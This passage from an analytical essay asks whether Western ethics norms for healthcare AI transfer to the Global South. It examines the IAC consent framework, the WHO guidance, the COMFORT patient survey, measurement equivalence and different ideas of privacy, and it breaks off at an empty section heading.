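# Do Western norms of privacy, consent, explainability and acceptability hold across cultures in healthcare AI?

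## What do ethics frameworks for AI in healthcare ask for, and why might they fail to transfer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare is software that learns from data to do work that clinicians and administrators would otherwise do. Some of it is used directly in patient care, such as programs that look for disease in scans, digital consultations and robots that assist surgeons. Some is used behind the scenes, for tasks such as allocating hospital beds or flagging fraud. Over the past decade, governments, companies, universities and international bodies have published ethics frameworks, which set out how people should build, buy and use such software. Those for healthcare overlap heavily. Under these frameworks, patients should know that AI plays a part in their care, have their data kept private, receive an explanation they can follow, and find the tool acceptable. They should also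 give informed consent, which means that they agree after being told what will happen, understand it, and are free to refuse.

These norms come largely from the medical ethics and law of Europe, North America and similar countries. They are usually called "Western", though the term covers many traditions. The norms also presuppose one patient with one trained clinician, enough time to talk, and another treatment available if the patient says no. Critics doubt that they carry over to the Global South, a loose name for the countries of Africa, Latin America and most of Asia, which are usually poorer or formerly colonised. There the nearest doctor may be hours away, and people may think differently about privacy or about who makes a medical decision. Shortage of care and cultural difference are separate reasons the norms might not transfer, but people arguing about AI ethics often conflate them.

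### One framework, step by step

*IAC* (Okolo and González Amador, 2023) turns these norms into a procedure, Informing, Assessment and Consent, for clinics to follow before they use AI on a patient. It starts from the observation that patients who trust their clinicians tend to keep appointments and follow treatment. Surveys of attitudes to medical AI suggest that patients worry about losing their say or their contact with the doctor, and that better communication eases the worry.

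The procedure begins with the practitioner telling the patient that the equipment or software contains AI and explaining its purpose, its role in the patient's care and the exact functions it will perform. The practitioner then explains what data the system collects and how, where the hospital will store it (on its own machines or in the cloud, for example), what access patients have to their records, and how others may use the data outside the patient's direct care. The patient should feel free to ask questions throughout.

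Okolo and González Amador count this briefing as a form of explanation. It is a modest one, because a practitioner can complete the IAC briefing without giving any reason for the system's output. Explainability usually means the degree to which people can get an understandable reason of that kind, such as why the software marked a scan as suspicious.

In the assessment step the practitioner asks, aloud or on paper, how acceptable the patient finds six things:

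- that the practitioner uses AI on them
- the technology as part of their treatment
- the technology in place of the practitioner
- the technology in support of the practitioner's work
- the technology's taking data from them
- the technology's access to their personal health data

The five possible answers are acceptable, slightly acceptable, neutral, slightly unacceptable and unacceptable. The practitioner then asks how comfortable the patient is with each of the same six points, on a matching scale from comfortable to uncomfortable. Okolo and González Amador separate the two questions because they use acceptability to mean whether the technology fits the patient's ethical values and expectations, while comfort is about how the patient feels. They illustrate comfort with the pelvic examination, where a plastic speculum can be easier on the patient than a metal one, but the provider sometimes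 chooses the instrument with little regard for her preference. The answers have no pass mark and are meant to prompt a conversation. Clinics may use a different scale.

The practitioner asks for consent only after this, by signature or by word of mouth. The patient decides separately whether AI may be used in their care and whether second or third parties may use their data, for instance to train the next version of the system. A patient may refuse the reuse of data and still receive the AI-assisted treatment. Patients can withdraw consent at any time, and those who turn the AI down should have a non-AI equivalent available.

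That last promise is the part of the framework that takes the most resources to keep. A hospital can keep it by asking one of its radiologists to read the scan, but a clinic that brought in the software because it had no radiologist can't.

### Three clinics on paper

Okolo and González Amador sketch three hypothetical places where a clinic might adopt IAC.

| | United States | Philippines | Kenya |
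|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Large research hospital | Clinic working with an industry research lab in the same country | Rural community health programme with charitable funding |
| Tool | $1.5 million system that looks for brain tumours in CT scans | System that scans for eye diseases | Smartphone app that screens for tuberculosis |
| Operators | Radiologists and technicians who know AI techniques | Nurses whose only contact with AI is through apps such as Facebook and YouTube | Community health workers with the equivalent of a high-school education |
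| Patients | Middle to high income, mostly college-educated; some work in technical fields | Low to medium wages; familiar with phones or computers, not with AI | Grade-school education; many do day labour on farms or care for children at home; at most a basic phone |
| Reason for using IAC | New government rules on AI in medical equipment | The lab wants to gauge the system's potential as a diagnostic tool | The funder advises it and trains the staff |

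The scenarios don't follow any patient through the briefing or the twelve questions, and Okolo and González Amador report no trial with real patients. Still, the details show where the procedure would be hard to carry out. The American hospital has staff who can answer questions and patients who have at least read about AI in the news. In the Philippine clinic, the nurses would have to explain something they understand about as well as their patients do. The lab also has a stake in the answers there, because it treats them partly as evidence about its product.

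Kenya is the hardest case for transferring these frameworks. Community health workers there are local people with short training who give basic care, often where there is no doctor. In the scenario, the workers know little or nothing about AI, and the patients have never heard of using it to find disease. Whether the technology stands in for the practitioner is an odd question when the practitioner is a neighbour using a phone and the alternative may be no screening at all.

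### The doubt inside the framework

In discussing the framework's limits, Okolo and González Amador write that acceptability, explainability and privacy "may not translate well to non-Western contexts", for two reasons. Where medical staff and facilities are scarce, the chance of urgent care through an AI tool may outweigh the need for a doctor to explain what the tool implies. Earlier research also found that users in the Global South and in the West think differently about privacy and algorithmic fairness. A practitioner may therefore first have to explain why data privacy should matter to the patient, which Okolo and González Amador call a task in itself. They add that they live in Western countries, the United States and the Netherlands, and that this has shaped their own values around privacy.

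The two reasons differ because scarcity would affect people of any culture and would ease if the government built a hospital nearby, whereas a different idea of privacy would remain. Okolo and González Amador offer no data of their own on either point. They cite other people's studies on privacy and raise scarcity as a possibility. Their paragraph is a hypothesis about where IAC will fail, and a fair one, since they had every incentive to present the framework as universal. They hope institutions will adapt IAC to their own needs, but they don't say which parts a clinic may change and which it must keep.

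### The WHO principles

IAC covers what happens between one practitioner and one patient. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued much broader guidance in 2021, and its main readers are health ministries. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, runs a joint group on health AI with WHO and reprinted the guidance in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). The table lists the guidance's six principles beside the matching parts of IAC.

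| WHO principle | What it involves | Counterpart in IAC |
|---|---|---|
| Protect autonomy | People keep control of medical decisions; privacy and valid informed consent | Briefing on data; two separate consents |
| Promote well-being, safety and the public interest | Tools meet standards of safety and accuracy before use, and someone keeps checking | None |
| Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility | Developers publish information before deployment; explanations suit the listener's capacity | Briefing on the AI |
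| Foster responsibility and accountability | Trained people use the tool in suitable conditions; those it harms get redress | None |
| Ensure inclusiveness and equity | Wide access, no bias, tools that work in poorer countries | None; left to other frameworks |
| Promote responsive and sustainable AI | Continuous assessment in real use; a fit with the health system and the environment | The twelve questions record patients' reactions, not the tool's performance |

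The two texts take similar positions on consent, but one difference matters a good deal in poor settings. WHO's expert group considers consent valid only if patients who withhold it keep access to essential services, and it says neither governments nor companies may offer inducements to agree. IAC goes further and promises an equivalent without AI. Both protections for patients who refuse assume that the essential service exists apart from the AI. WHO's *Informed consent during clinical care*, a short case study that accompanied the guidance, is closer to IAC's briefing. It says physicians should explain why they are using AI, how it works, whether anyone can explain its outputs, what happens to the data, and what weaknesses the tool has, including biases and past data breaches.

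In the ITU edition, WHO's experts describe ethical principles as universal and add that their implementation may differ with the cultural, religious or other social context. They base the principles on requirements they consider uncontroversial: avoid harm, do good where possible, treat people fairly, and respect people's interests in decisions about their own lives. They concede in a footnote that the best-known modern statement of such principles, by the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, is not universally accepted.

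On this view, clinics in Kenya and Ohio owe patients the same thing but may deliver it differently. Okolo and González Amador's doubt goes further, because if a concept does not translate, delivering it differently will not solve the problem.

The guidance is more concrete about shortages of health workers and treatment. It accepts that an AI tool whose risks outweigh its benefits in a rich country may be worth using in a country that lacks health workers, where the alternative is a wrong diagnosis. But it warns against giving large numbers of people an accurate diagnosis and no treatment. It also criticises tools whose makers design for high-income populations and know little about the people who will use them elsewhere, including which languages and scripts they read.

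WHO has since added to its 2021 guidance without replacing it. Its *Artificial intelligence* page lists guidance, dated March 2025, on large multi-modal models, the systems behind today's general chatbots. According to a summary, WHO's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* supplement on these models gives the main responsibility to governments, which should fund public computing power and data sets and set legal terms for health services' adoption of the models. In *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health* (2026), the Director-General still counted the 2021 guidance among WHO's key products in January 2026. The same document records that member states want harmonised global standards, and WHO plans a new digital health strategy for 2028 to 2033.

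The newest text is WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026). It covers research and the committees that review it, not ordinary care, but it devotes a chapter to low- and middle-income countries. The chapter's topics include data colonialism (extracting health data from poorer countries for the profit of others) and ethics dumping (running a study abroad that an ethics committee at home would not allow). Both concerns are about power, and either could harm a patient who understands and shares every Western norm.

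### Who wrote the frameworks

One reason to suspect that AI ethics carries local assumptions is that so few places have produced it. Sethi's *Reframing AI Governance with LMIC-Led Leadership* (LMIC stands for low- and middle-income countries) cites two counts of AI ethics documents, neither limited to health. The older, by Anna Jobin and colleagues in 2019, is now mostly of historical interest. It covered 84 documents, most of them from rich countries, and found wide agreement on a few principles: transparency appeared in 86%, justice in 81%, and avoiding harm and accountability in 71% each. Privacy, the norm that critics most often call Western, appeared in only 56%.

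The later count, by Nicholas Corrêa and colleagues in 2023, covered about 200 documents. Western Europe and North America produced 66% of them, while Africa, South Asia and Latin America together produced less than 5%. Thirteen countries accounted for 77%.

The concentration is even greater for clinical AI. Khan, Hoodbhoy and colleagues (2024), in *Frameworks for procurement, integration, monitoring, and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools*, searched four databases up to June 2022, screened 17,537 articles and kept the 25 that offered a framework or guidelines for bringing AI into clinics. All 25 corresponding authors worked in high-income countries, 13 of them in the United States. Of the 172 authors, 167 were from high-income countries and one, from Uganda, was from a low-income country. The review included only articles in English, so it will have missed some work from Latin America,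 China and francophone Africa, but the gap is too wide for language to explain all of it.

Figures on where the frameworks were tested are harder to find, because these reviews count authors, not clinics. Khan and colleagues found that 21 of the 25 frameworks dealt with planning, 13 with putting the tool into use, and six with acting on what a clinic learns afterwards. Advice on what to do once a tool is used with real patients is scarce everywhere. Patients also get little attention in these articles, where "user acceptability" mostly refers to whether clinicians and nurses find the tool easy to use and worth the effort.

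A document's place of origin does not make it wrong about other places, and not all AI principles come from the West. China, Japan and Singapore had issued their own before WHO published its guidance. WHO held its first meeting on the subject in Miami in 2017 (Reis et al., 2023, *Global health and big data*), and a consultant in France led the writing. But the ITU edition lists 21 outside experts, 12 of whom worked in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Excluding those in Japan and Singapore, which are rich, nine remain, including one from China. This group agreed that the principles were universal, which is some evidence against the charge that they are merely Western, though experts in bioethics and computing may share more with one another than with patients in their own countries.

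### Four ways a norm can fail

Critics who say that a Western norm does not transfer can mean different things, and each calls for different evidence and a different remedy.

A norm may *change meaning* when people in the new place hear the word, or its translation, and think of something else. A practitioner could then follow every step of IAC and get answers to all twelve questions, but the patient would have understood the questions differently from how the practitioner meant them. This can happen without moving to a distant culture, since "acceptability" already means one thing in IAC and another in most of the articles that Khan and colleagues reviewed. Researchers say a questionnaire has measurement equivalence when equal scores in two groups reflect equal underlying attitudes. Without it, a ranking of countries by how acceptable their patients find AI means very little. This is a difficulty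 for any survey as large as the one that has since covered patients in 43 countries.

The norm may instead have *a lower rank*. Patients understand privacy much as the framework's writers do, and want it, but they put something else first when they cannot have both. Okolo and González Amador's point about urgent care is an example. A person with a three-week cough may well prefer a result today to an explanation of cloud storage. Such a ranking can come from values, as when someone puts their family's peace of mind above their own wish to know. It can also come from scarcity of care, in which case it is likely to shift when care becomes easier to get.

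A norm can fail through *a lack of means*, when everyone agrees on what it requires and that it matters, but nobody can carry it out. For example, a health worker has not been trained to explain the app, a country has no data protection law or no office to enforce it, or there is no second test to offer a patient who refuses. The cause is usually a shortage of money, staff or infrastructure, so the same failure also occurs in rich countries. WHO's experts expected similar problems there, including a lack of treatment after diagnosis, when health services use AI to reach marginalised communities.

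Finally, a norm may fail to transfer because of *a lack of justification*. Even if people understand the norm and the clinic could carry it out, the reasons behind it may not hold in that place. Individual consent, for example, rests on the idea that the person whose body is at stake should decide. Whether that idea has the same force where families have always decided together is a moral question. A survey cannot settle it, because people can reject a norm that protects them or tolerate a practice that wrongs them.

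Differences of meaning, rank and justification may all have cultural roots, while a lack of means usually comes down to resources, but all four can look the same to an observer. Suppose a farm labourer in the Kenyan scenario agrees to the tuberculosis screening and asks nothing about her data. The word "data" may not suggest anything private to her, or it may, but she wants the result more. She may have a question but know that the health worker cannot answer it. Or an elder or husband in her community may already have agreed on her behalf, and it may be disputed whether the worker owes her a separate conversation. A researcher who notes only that she did not ask cannot tell which explanation is right. To find out, the researcher would have to interview her, offer the same choice to people in the same district who can afford a private doctor, and see what happens when the health worker has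 the training and a second test to offer, though the results would not settle what she is owed.

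## What do patients in different countries say they want, and can the answers be compared?

Surveys are the simplest way to find out whether patients outside the West want what the frameworks promise. The largest international one comes from COMFORT, an EU-funded research network led by the Charité hospital in Berlin. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Earlier studies of patients had covered one or two countries each.

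Staff handed out the questionnaire or left it in waiting rooms between February and November 2023. About half of the patients were visiting radiology departments, which see people with many kinds of illness. Eight of the 26 questions covered the patient's background and general view of AI, and six each covered trust in AI, AI in diagnosis, and preferences and worries. Busch and colleagues define the Global South as the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations) and China, which places 8,951 of the patients in the Global North and 4,855 in the Global South.

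### What the patients answered

The percentages below leave out patients who skipped the question.

| Answer | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers an accurate AI whose reasoning is comprehensible to a more accurate one whose reasoning is not | 70.6% | 69.4% |
| Worries that AI will compromise personal data | 53.4% | 52.8% |
| Would rather visit a facility that uses AI | 71.6% | 71.4% |
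| Has a positive view of AI in medicine | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Wants health care to use more AI | 61.4% | 65.8% |
| Trusts AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis | 42.3% | 45.9% |
| Would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision | 38.7% | 50.4% |
| Accepts AI even for severe illness | 37.0% | 28.6% |
| Welcomes AI that reads X-rays | 61.3% | 55.8% |
| Welcomes AI that diagnoses cancer | 56.9% | 50.7% |
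| Welcomes AI as a doctor's second opinion | 72.4% | 60.3% |
| Wants doctor and AI to diagnose together, with the doctor deciding | 75.3% | 68.6% |
| Wants AI to diagnose alone | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Worries that AI will reduce contact with doctors | 65.7% | 54.8% |
| Worries that AI will replace doctors | 67.5% | 51.8% |
| Worries that AI will raise costs | 56.7% | 58.6% |

Patients in the North and the South gave almost the same answers on privacy and explanation, which critics often call Western concerns. They differed more on questions about the doctor's role. Southern patients were more willing to trust an AI with a vital decision and less afraid that it would replace their doctor. They were also three times as likely to want AI to diagnose alone, though only one in thirteen did. But fewer of them wanted it as a second opinion or would accept it for a severe illness.

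The answers vary more by continent than they do between North and South.

| Answer | Europe | Asia | North America | South America | Africa | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients surveyed | 5,764 | 3,473 | 2,284 | 1,336 | 728 | 221 |
| Prefers comprehensible AI | 67.6% | 62.8% | 80.3% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| Worries about personal data | 47.6% | 51.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 60.2% |
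| Wants the doctor to decide | 76.9% | 66.9% | 73.9% | 72.0% | 68.9% | 79.9% |
| Wants AI to diagnose alone | 2.6% | 7.1% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Has a positive view of AI in medicine | 55.2% | 61.7% | 62.9% | 52.7% | 50.6% | 48.1% |
| Would rather visit a facility with AI | 69.8% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 62.6% | 77.1% | 61.9% |

On explanation, Asia and South America differ by 18 percentage points, and most patients from both continents are classed as Southern. The Southern average of 69.4% therefore describes neither continent well. Continents are also crude categories. "North America" here follows UN geography, which groups Mexico and Costa Rica with Canada.

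Europeans worried least about their data, which is surprising if privacy is a particularly Western concern. But worry is a poor measure of how much people value privacy. A patient may be unworried because she doesn't care who sees her records, or because she lives under a strict data protection law and assumes it works.

African patients were the most likely to choose a facility with AI, yet only half of them had a positive view of medical AI, and 18% had a negative one, the highest share on any continent. Busch and colleagues found a milder form of this mismatch in the whole sample. They suggest that patients may see AI as a sign that the whole hospital is modern. If so, choosing a hospital with AI is weak evidence that patients approve of the AI.

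### What this does to the claim that the preferences are Western

These answers make it hard to believe the strong claim that people outside Europe and North America don't much want explanations or data protection, at least for hospital patients. Two-thirds or more wanted comprehensible AI on every continent except Asia, where 63% did. Busch and colleagues also found that this preference held across ages, education levels and states of health, with mostly non-significant differences.

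A weaker claim still holds, which is that the norms rank lower when they compete with something else. COMFORT covers only one such trade-off, between explanation and accuracy, and patients weren't told how much more accurate the incomprehensible system would be. *Perspectives of Patients About Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Khullar, Casalino and colleagues, 2022) reports a December 2019 survey that asked 926 Americans how they would feel about a diagnosis from a program that could not explain it. If the program was right 90% of the time, 71.5% were uncomfortable, compared with 58% if it was right 98% of the time. The Americans surveyed wanted explanations, but some would give them up for greater accuracy.

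In this survey, 42% of the Americans were comfortable with accurate but unexplained diagnoses. Busch and colleagues misreport this as the share who were uncomfortable, and conclude that their own patients' wish for explanation is considerably stronger. With the correct figure, the American and international results look much more alike, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

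Nobody in the COMFORT hospitals had to choose between an unexplained AI and no diagnosis at all, which is the choice that worries critics most. The survey does offer some evidence that a shortage of doctors doesn't make people want AI to work alone. If it did, support for this should be highest in Africa, but it is 3.5% there, half the Asian figure. This evidence is weak because patients who filled in the form had already reached a hospital with doctors.

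### Who answered

Patients could take part only if they could complete the questionnaire independently in one of 26 languages. These included Hindi, Malayalam, Thai and Vietnamese, but not Arabic or any indigenous African language. The network has members in Ilorin, Nigeria, and Byumba, Rwanda, where patients who speak mainly Yoruba or Kinyarwanda would have had to answer in another language, such as English or French, or be left out.

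Of the 728 African patients, 55% had a university degree, compared with 36% of the Europeans, and only 39 had no more than an elementary school diploma. The African patients' median age was 32, compared with 55 in Europe. The sample includes almost no one like the Kenyan farm labourer in Okolo and González Amador's scenario, who has a grade-school education and a basic phone.

The surplus of graduates in the sample may have skewed the results less than one would expect, because education had no significant association with general attitudes to AI. Attitudes varied far more with patients' health and their knowledge of AI. Among patients who had never heard of AI, 38% viewed its medical use positively, compared with 83% of self-described experts. Among those in very poor health, 56% had a negative view, compared with under 7% of those in very good health. These gaps are much larger than any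 between North and South. But people who can't read the form are missing from every subgroup, and no statistical adjustment can recover their views.

Patients at the same hospital also tended to answer alike. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that lies between sites, was 0.22, which Busch and colleagues say "precluded meaningful country-level comparisons". As a rule of thumb, clustering multiplies the sampling variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per site and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With about 187 patients per hospital, the factor is about 42, so the 13,806 answers provide about as much information as 330 independent ones.

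The estimate is rough because the correlation will differ from question to question, but it implies that a gap between North and South has to approach ten points before it can be distinguished from ordinary differences between hospitals. The gaps on losing doctors and on vital decisions are that large. The one-point gaps on explanation and privacy are good evidence against a huge difference, but the real difference could still be several points.

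### Equal answers, unequal attitudes

A perfect sample would not remove the other difficulty, which is that the same answer may not reflect the same attitude in two places. The previous section called the missing property measurement equivalence. Psychologists make it precise with a model of how a person comes to give an answer:

*x* = τ + λη + ε

Here *x* is the answer, say from 1 to 5, and η is the unobserved underlying attitude, on a scale where 0 is average. The loading λ is how many points the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is 0. The error ε covers everything else, such as a misread question, and averages out over many people.

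Suppose patients in two countries rate their trust in medical AI. Both groups have an average attitude of η = 0, and in both λ = 0.8. In country A the intercept is 3.0 and in country B it is 3.5, perhaps because the translated word for "trust" is milder there, or because people think it rude to mark a hospital down. The average answers are then

- A: 3.0 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.0
- B: 3.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.5

Patients in both countries feel the same, but those in country B appear half a point more trusting. An analyst who assumed that both intercepts were 3.0 would calculate an attitude of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for country B and might look for its cultural causes.

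The error can also hide a real difference. If patients in A had a true attitude of 0.625, their average answer would also be 3.5, and the countries would look identical. This is the more troubling case for COMFORT, because its most striking result is similarity across countries.

Researchers distinguish three levels of equivalence:

- *Configural*: the same questions go together in each country, so that six questions about trust reflect one attitude everywhere.
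- *Metric*: the loadings λ are equal as well. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether poor health goes with distrust equally strongly in both places.
- *Scalar*: the intercepts τ are equal too. Only at this level can they safely compare averages.

To test for these, researchers fit the model to all the countries at once, then force the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts as well, and check how much worse the model fits at each step. By a common convention, a level fails if the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.010.

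Busch and colleagues report no test of whether the COMFORT questionnaire is equivalent across its 26 languages. They drew on a review of 23 earlier studies, interviews with ten patients in Berlin and a panel from seven countries, then tried the questions on ten more Berlin patients and piloted them on another hundred. In the pilot, answers to the questions in each group were consistent with one another and the model fitted, with an index of 0.956. This is good evidence that the questionnaire works in Berlin.

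A test of equivalence would be difficult anyway for the question on comprehensible AI, because patients picked one of two options and the test needs several questions that reflect the same attitude. The 70% figure therefore depends on whether 26 versions of "the decision path is clearly comprehensible" describe the same thing.

The COMFORT answers allow a crude check on whether Southern patients are generally more likely than Northern ones to choose the ends of a scale, which would distort every comparison. When asked for their general view of medical AI, 25% of Southern patients chose one of the two extreme answers, compared with 15% of Northern patients. But on the question about personal data, 24% chose an extreme answer in both regions, so a general tendency is unlikely to fully explain the first gap.

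Small differences in wording can move answers within one country as far as the gaps between countries at issue here. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 people living in the United States to choose between a specialist and an AI clinic, and they split 52.9% to 47.1%. Some of them read that their own doctor usually recommended the AI clinic and that the nurse had already found appointments there. This multiplied the odds of choosing AI by 1.25, which is a shift of five or six percentage points when people are so evenly divided. A statement that studies had shown the AI to be more accurate multiplied the odds by 1.48.

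Even the term "AI" affects patients' answers. In *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, Lindinger, Schiermeier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 470 heart patients in six European countries about decisions on implanting a defibrillator. Patients were significantly more willing to leave these decisions to "personalised risk prediction" than to "AI", although the two overlap in practice. If the term "AI" has different associations in Hanoi and Berlin, answers to any question that contains it will differ as a result.

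### Scales that researchers have tested

Tests of AI attitude scales across countries have had mixed results, and the failures don't follow a North-South divide. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) used a four-item scale of general attitudes to AI to compare 511 Poles, 230 Britons and 300 Americans. The four items grouped together in all three countries, but the loadings, which show how strongly each item is tied to the overall attitude, matched only after the researchers let one vary, for the statement that AI is positive for humanity. Scalar equivalence, which is needed to compare average scores, failed clearly, with a drop of 0.025 in the fit index. Average scores on this scale are therefore not safely comparable even between three countries that most people would call Western. The samples may be part of the reason, since the Polish one was older and came from a different survey firm. *Adaptation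 and Psychometric Properties of an Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (AIAS-4)*, a study of nurses in Peru, found the same scale equivalent between men and women, but that doesn't show that scores can be compared between Peru and Poland.

*Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence*, by Sindermann, Sha and colleagues, presents a scale that measures acceptance and fear of AI separately. The scale had the same structure and equal loadings in German, Chinese and British samples. The supplement reports no test of whether the intercepts were also equal, so the results support comparing relationships across these samples but not averages. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tested both loadings and intercepts for a nine-country scale of support for military AI. The loadings matched, but the intercepts failed the test when support was treated as one attitude (fit dropped by 0.015)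 and only just passed when it was treated as two (0.009).

These problems of comparison are not specific to AI. *Measurement Invariance of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index* found that a widely used well-being questionnaire failed the scalar test across 15 European countries. The problems also don't arise only when Western ideas are applied elsewhere. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, a comparison of Chinese and American respondents, included a scale of trust in people such as ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives. The scale was much less reliable in the American sample. The paper suggests this is because these people form a recognisable category between close family and strangers in China, but may not in the United States.

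Scales can still be equivalent across rich and poor countries. *The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales are suitable for use* reports that a scale of problems with water met or closely approached the scalar standard in the United States, Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil and Uganda. A five-item scale of people's confidence that they can learn to use AI also reached scalar equivalence in 12 countries, including Brazil and South Africa. Both scales cover things people can judge from their own lives. A hypothetical machine that diagnoses cancer is harder to picture, and people will imagine it differently. No one appears to have tested a scale of patients' trust in medical AI for scalar equivalence across rich and poor countries.

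### Acceptance and acceptability

It is also unclear exactly what surveys like COMFORT measure. A patient can go along with a tool without finding it acceptable. In 2017 the health researchers Mandeep Sekhon, Martin Cartwright and Jill Francis defined acceptability as the extent to which people who deliver or receive an intervention consider it appropriate, given how they think and feel about it. They split it into seven components, some of which COMFORT covers.

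| Component | What it means for the patient | COMFORT's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Affective attitude | How they feel about the intervention | Good: general view of AI, X-rays, cancer |
| Burden | How much effort taking part requires | None |
| Ethicality | Whether it fits their values | None directly |
| Intervention coherence | Whether they understand it and how it works | Only a self-rating of knowledge about AI in general |
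| Opportunity costs | What they must give up to take part | Partial: worries about cost and contact with doctors |
| Perceived effectiveness | Whether they think it will work | Good: the trust questions |
| Self-efficacy | Whether they feel able to do what it requires | None |

IAC's twelve questions cover a different set of components, since its "acceptability" is close to ethicality and its "comfort" is close to affective attitude. Of the three components that COMFORT leaves out, ethicality seems the most likely to differ across cultures. A patient may like a tuberculosis app and expect it to work, yet think it wrong for a stranger's software to detect her illness before her family knows of it.

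Much survey research on AI starts instead from the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989. It predicts whether people will use a technology based on how useful and easy to use they think it is. A 2003 successor, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, adds social influence (whether people who matter to you think you should use it) and facilitating conditions (whether you have the resources and support). The four-item scale that failed across Poland, Britain and the United States draws on both models.

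These models suit an office worker deciding whether to adopt new software better than they suit patients. A nurse or health worker usually operates the tool, so ease of use hardly describes the patient's experience. The models also assume that the user could decline. Where the AI is the only test available, an intention to use it may reflect the lack of an alternative. Both models leave out whether the tool fits a person's values and whether the person trusts the institution behind it. Social influence is the closest factor to a family's role in medical decisions, but it treats relatives as a pressure on an individual who decides alone.

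Single items can also stop working when they are used with a different population. One item in the four-item scale reads "I believe that AI will improve my work". This may have no clear meaning for a day labourer on a farm, who might give it the lowest mark even though she is happy for a program to read her X-ray. In the model, the item would have a different intercept or loading for workers like her than for clerks in Leeds.

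Some researchers have responded by adding what they think is missing. Al-Dabbas, Khandakji and colleagues (2026), in *Patient attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Jordanian Healthcare*, kept perceived usefulness and added trust, privacy, and empathy and human contact to a survey of 500 hospital patients. *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making*, a study of young people in Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, added perceived risk and confidence in institutions, and used an Arabic questionnaire. Such additions make a survey fit its setting better but make its scores harder to compare with those from other surveys. A scale that works everywhere will tend to contain only what all places have in common, so it may miss what is distinctive about each one.

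### Newer surveys and the COMFORT follow-up

The surveys published since COMFORT don't solve the problem of comparison. Lindinger and colleagues collected answers between April and December 2025 and found that heart patients wanted transparency and rejected both mandatory use of AI and full delegation to it. That agrees with COMFORT, although all six countries surveyed are in western Europe. They compared average scores between Germany, the Netherlands and Britain without naming a test of equivalence in their methods.

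*Health equity and public acceptance of large language models in healthcare* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest sample, with 35,861 adults in a representative survey of 150 Chinese cities in mid-2024. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their acceptance of language models in healthcare at 64.3 on average. This is a solid figure for China, but we can't tell whether acceptance is higher or lower in Brazil, because no one has asked the same question there. Even if someone had, researchers couldn't test whether a single rating measured the same thing in both countries.

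Studies of trust are also hard to compare because they define trust in widely different ways. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers from 2022 to 2024 on public trust in health AI. Some defined trust in terms of competence and others in terms of benevolence or a willingness to be vulnerable, so even two surveys in the same city could be measuring different things. Across the papers, trust was higher when AI supported health professionals than when it replaced them, which fits the COMFORT patients' wish for the doctor to decide.

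COMFORT surveyed patients in 2023, before many had much experience with chatbots. Keno Bressem, one of the study's senior authors, said in a Technical University of Munich press release that attitudes may have changed since (Hellmich, 2025). The network was by then repeating the survey with the same questionnaire, and the results do not appear to be out yet. The repeat should show how views have changed at each hospital, but using the same wording will keep any mismatch between languages. Because the 2023 data are public, researchers could already test whether the rating questions are equivalent across languages, at least for those with several hundred respondents.

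## Is privacy understood differently outside the West?

In the COMFORT survey, patients in the Global North and the Global South worried about their personal data at almost the same rate. The question didn't cover whom they wanted to keep it from, which might be anyone from an insurer or a hacker to in-laws who share the patient's phone.

### Three ideas of privacy

Most data protection laws and AI ethics frameworks treat privacy as a person's control over information about herself. In 1967 the American legal scholar Alan Westin gave the classic definition of privacy as the claim of individuals, groups or institutions to decide when, how and how far others learn about them. Lawmakers have mainly adopted the part about individuals. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, each person can see and correct the records an organisation holds on them, and in some cases have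 those records erased. IAC's separate consent for the reuse of data applies the same idea. On this view, a disclosure usually wrongs the patient if she did not permit it.

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed an alternative called contextual integrity. A flow of information is right if it fits the norms of the setting it comes from. Checking this requires specifying whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes, for instance in confidence or because the law requires it. The patient's consent is only one of the possible terms. When a patient tells her doctor about a miscarriage, the flow fits the norms of medicine. If the doctor then tells her employer, the recipient has changed and the flow breaks those norms. Nissenbaum treats a broken norm as a warning, and then asks whether the new flow serves the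 people affected, and the purposes of the setting, better than the old one did.

Under relational privacy, the members of a family or community negotiate what information enters or leaves the group. In HAINet's *Who Gets to Decide What is Ethical Health AI*, the physician Kiran Raj Pandey says that patients and families in South Asia often prefer the doctor to tell the family first about a life-threatening illness. The family then decides how to tell the patient. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), an exploratory study with citizens and professionals in Latin America, describes the patient as someone who cannot be meaningfully separated from the family. It proposes health chatbots that let people share what they learn with relatives and neighbours.

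This idea has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, each person still has secrets but manages them through relationships, and relatives have some claim to know. In the strong form, the family holds the information, and no member has a special right to keep it from the rest.

### One message on a household phone

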